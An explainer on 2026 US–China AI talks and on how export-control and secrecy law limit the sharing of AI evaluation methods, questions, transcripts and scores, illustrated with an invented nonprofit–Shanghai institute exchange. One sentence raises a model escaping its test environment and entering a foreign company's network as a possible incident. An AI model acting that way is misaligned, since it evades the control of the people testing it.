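Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. The previous round was in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses the term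 "super intelligence".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to making a promise about evaluations. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list this topic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public materials do not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents count or what should follow an alert.

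Chinese officials hoped to settle those questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people involved in the talks, listed shared risk grades, notification deadlines and what information to share as possible topics for November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The report mentions no arrangement for sharing test results. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

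None of these announcements changes the law on sharing findings. They create no licence exception, no exemption from China's technology catalogue and no approval for releasing a state or work secret. According to Wang Zhiyuan's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the US trade representative kept even chip export controls off the September agenda. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the link between the dialogue and those controls as one of the issues still to be addressed.

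Both governments also tightened their rules during the talks. China published its draft controls on 23 AI technologies as the dialogue was making progress (Chan 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The United States tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

Most evaluation findings may not fit the incident channel. Abiri (2026) points out in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in Caixin, that a notification system works only after something has gone wrong. An evaluation is meant to find the problem earlier. A model escaping its test environment and entering a foreign company's network is plausibly an incident, but a score showing that it could do so probably isn't, unless the governments define "incident" broadly.

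The dialogue may still become useful. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details. Evaluators can already do this themselves with published methods and scores. They can also tell officials which materials they would exchange if the law allowed it, which would give the two sides something specific to authorise.

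### An invented exchange with a Shanghai institute

The following case is invented. An American nonprofit and a Shanghai institute want to compare how well AI models handle technical work, including biology. The nonprofit has six things to share:

- a 20-page method
- test software
- 300 held-out questions with reference answers, 60 of them on producing listed pathogens
- 5,000 transcripts
- a table of scores
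- one unpublished elicitation technique.

The Chinese package has the same structure. The other 240 questions in each set cover mathematics, programming and planning. Each organisation ran each of its questions about the same number of times, so roughly 1,000 of its transcripts concern pathogens. The elicitation technique is a scaffold, a program that divides a task among several copies of a model.

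Both organisations tested public models at their own expense, and neither promised anyone secrecy. The institute is not on the Entity List, has no military or ministry client and handles no state secrets. An expert has checked that none of the nonprofit's material covers military subjects, which would make it subject to the ITAR. The nonprofit also plans to publish a paper analysing where the models fail.

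The table gives the likely position of each part. The Chinese column covers the institute's matching file and assumes the October 2026 draft is still a draft.

| Part | Sending it from the US | Sending its counterpart from China | Deciding fact | Safest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-page method | EAR99; outside the EAR once posted | Outside the draft catalogue | Whether the marking guide gives production steps | Publish, then discuss |
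| Test software | EAR99 | Usually free; register before licensing listed technology abroad | Which tools come with it | Check the tools, then publish the code |
| 240 general questions | EAR99; no licence | Usually free | Whether they contain real records or sensitive data | Keep them at home; swap a few samples |
| 60 pathogen questions | Probably 1E001 or 1E351; licence needed | Check the catalogue and dual-use list; a licence may be necessary | Whether the answers contain a controlled step | Keep them at home |
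| About 4,000 general transcripts | EAR99; no licence | Usually free once personal data are removed | What the testers pasted in | Send a reviewed sample |
| About 1,000 pathogen transcripts | Licence needed for any with a controlled step | Check both lists | Whether the model got that step right | Keep them at home |
| Scores | No licence | Free | Who commissioned the test | Publish or exchange |
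| Elicitation technique | EAR99, without sample answers on pathogens | Register before licensing it abroad if it meets the agent thresholds | What the scaffold can do | Describe its effect; withhold the code |

The partners can start without asking either government for permission. They publish both methods and hashes of their question sets, and agree to test one open-weight model as well as the models they care about. Then they exchange score tables.

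Suppose the partners report that the open model got 70% of the nonprofit's general questions right and 55% of the institute's. On pathogen questions, the figures are 55% and 40%. Both gaps are 15 points. With 240 general questions on each side, the luck of which questions each team wrote would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points, so the partners have good evidence of a real difference between their general tests. With only 60 pathogen questions on each side, luck could produce a gap of about 18 points, so the pathogen gap could be chance.

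They can investigate the general gap safely. The published methods might show that the nonprofit gave the model ten attempts at each question and the institute gave it one. The institute could then repeat its test with ten attempts and report the new score, without either side sending a question across the border.

The pathogen result is harder to resolve. Each side could write more questions and test again at home, which costs money but needs no export licence. The nonprofit could apply for a licence to show the institute a few reference answers, but it would have little reason to unless a large gap remained after the new tests.

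The nonprofit should tell the institute only what the scaffold does, such as raising the planning score from 60% to 72%. Sending the code might be lawful as an EAR99 export, but the nonprofit should first decide whether it wants the institute to have a more capable agent.

### Changing one fact

The next table changes one fact at a time on the American side. It also includes the analysis that the nonprofit plans to print in its paper. Part of that analysis describes steps in producing listed pathogens. The last column covers the case where the nonprofit has already posted that row's item without restrictions.

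| Part | Original case | Developer must approve publication | Institute is on the Entity List | Item already posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | No licence | No EAR licence, but the contract may forbid sharing | Licence until posted | No licence |
| 240 general questions | No licence | Same as the method | Licence | No licence |
| 60 pathogen questions | Licence | Licence | Licence, probably refused | No licence |
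| Analysis intended for the paper | No licence | Licence for controlled parts until the developer clears them | No licence | No licence |
| Scores | No licence | Contract may forbid sharing | Publish first | No licence |
| Elicitation technique | No licence | Contract may forbid sharing | Licence | No licence |

The confidentiality clause changes the export status of only one row, the analysis, which loses the fundamental-research exclusion. Its parts about pathogens therefore need a licence until the developer approves them. The EAR99 material stays EAR99, but sharing it could breach the contract.

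A similar change in China would have a wider effect. If a ministry had commissioned the institute's test, even the scores could become a work secret.

Listing the institute affects nearly everything unpublished. The 240 mathematics, programming and planning questions now need a licence, although their contents are the same. The analysis doesn't need one because the fundamental-research exclusion still covers it. A bare percentage may not need one either, as it is hardly "technology", but posting the scores first avoids having to argue the point. A committee drafting a public standard might still be able to discuss the EAR99 parts.

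The nonprofit can receive the institute's files, since the Entity List controls exports to the listed organisation. But the nonprofit's comments on those files may count as exports, so the exchange would be rather one-sided.

A partner's status can change quickly, so the nonprofit should check the US export blacklist on the day of each transfer. On 24 November 2026, Caixin reported that the United States had added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, to the list.

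It should also find out who owns the institute. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to organisations at least 50% owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025. Unless BIS has renewed the suspension, the restrictions may now apply to these organisations.

By contrast, if the nonprofit had already published all 60 pathogen questions with their answers, it could send them to anyone in China without an EAR licence. It would still need to check the transcripts, because a model's answer may contain a step missing from the published reference answer. The questions would also no longer be held out, so later scores on them would mean less.

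The institute can't make the same change as easily, because MOFCOM's automatic licences for biomedical technology may not cover an open posting. If the pathogen answers match entries on China's lists, the institute should get advice before posting them.

### Signs that an exchange has gone wrong

An exchange usually goes wrong through a series of small events. A partner asks for just one of the withheld answers, or someone nobody has checked joins the video call. A colleague moves the conversation to a personal messaging account. The Shanghai institute announces a new military funder, or an access log records someone there downloading a folder meant only for American staff.

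When the nonprofit receives files, the clearest warning sign is a marking of 秘密, 机密 or 绝密. A sender's request not to mention a file to the institute should be nearly as concerning, even if the file is unmarked.

The nonprofit should stop the transfer, revoke the partner's access and restrict access to the file within its own office. It should keep the file, the messages and the logs, since deleting them could look like concealment. Then it should call a lawyer before asking the partner what happened, because a careless email about the mistake can release the same information again.

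An organisation that releases EAR-controlled material by mistake can voluntarily disclose the release to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. It sends a short first notice soon after discovering the problem, investigates, and normally submits a full account within 180 days. When BIS sets a penalty, it counts voluntary disclosure in the organisation's favour and can count a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against the organisation. Disclosure does not guarantee leniency. If anyone acted wilfully, the lawyer will also have to consider the Justice Department, which handles criminal cases.

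A licence cannot make an earlier transfer lawful. Under Part 748, BIS treats a licence as void if the applicant hid certain earlier dealings with the item. The nonprofit should therefore disclose the mistake before it applies for a licence to send more of the same kind of material.

Under the ITAR, disclosing an ordinary violation is voluntary, but anyone who knows of an actual or proposed transfer of controlled data to China must tell the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls immediately. So an evaluator who finds weapons advice in a transcript already sent to Shanghai can't spend weeks deciding whether to report it.

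If the institute has sent something secret by mistake, nobody at the nonprofit should read further, copy it or discuss its contents. A lawyer who knows Chinese law should contact the institute's secrecy office, because the institute must act at once to limit the leak and report it. Staff who opened the file should get advice before travelling to China.

A disclosure to BIS can also put the Chinese colleague at risk, because the full account will name the people who received the American file and, if written carelessly, might describe everything they sent back. The nonprofit has to describe its own transfer fully, but it should ask its lawyer whether the account needs to include the Chinese files.
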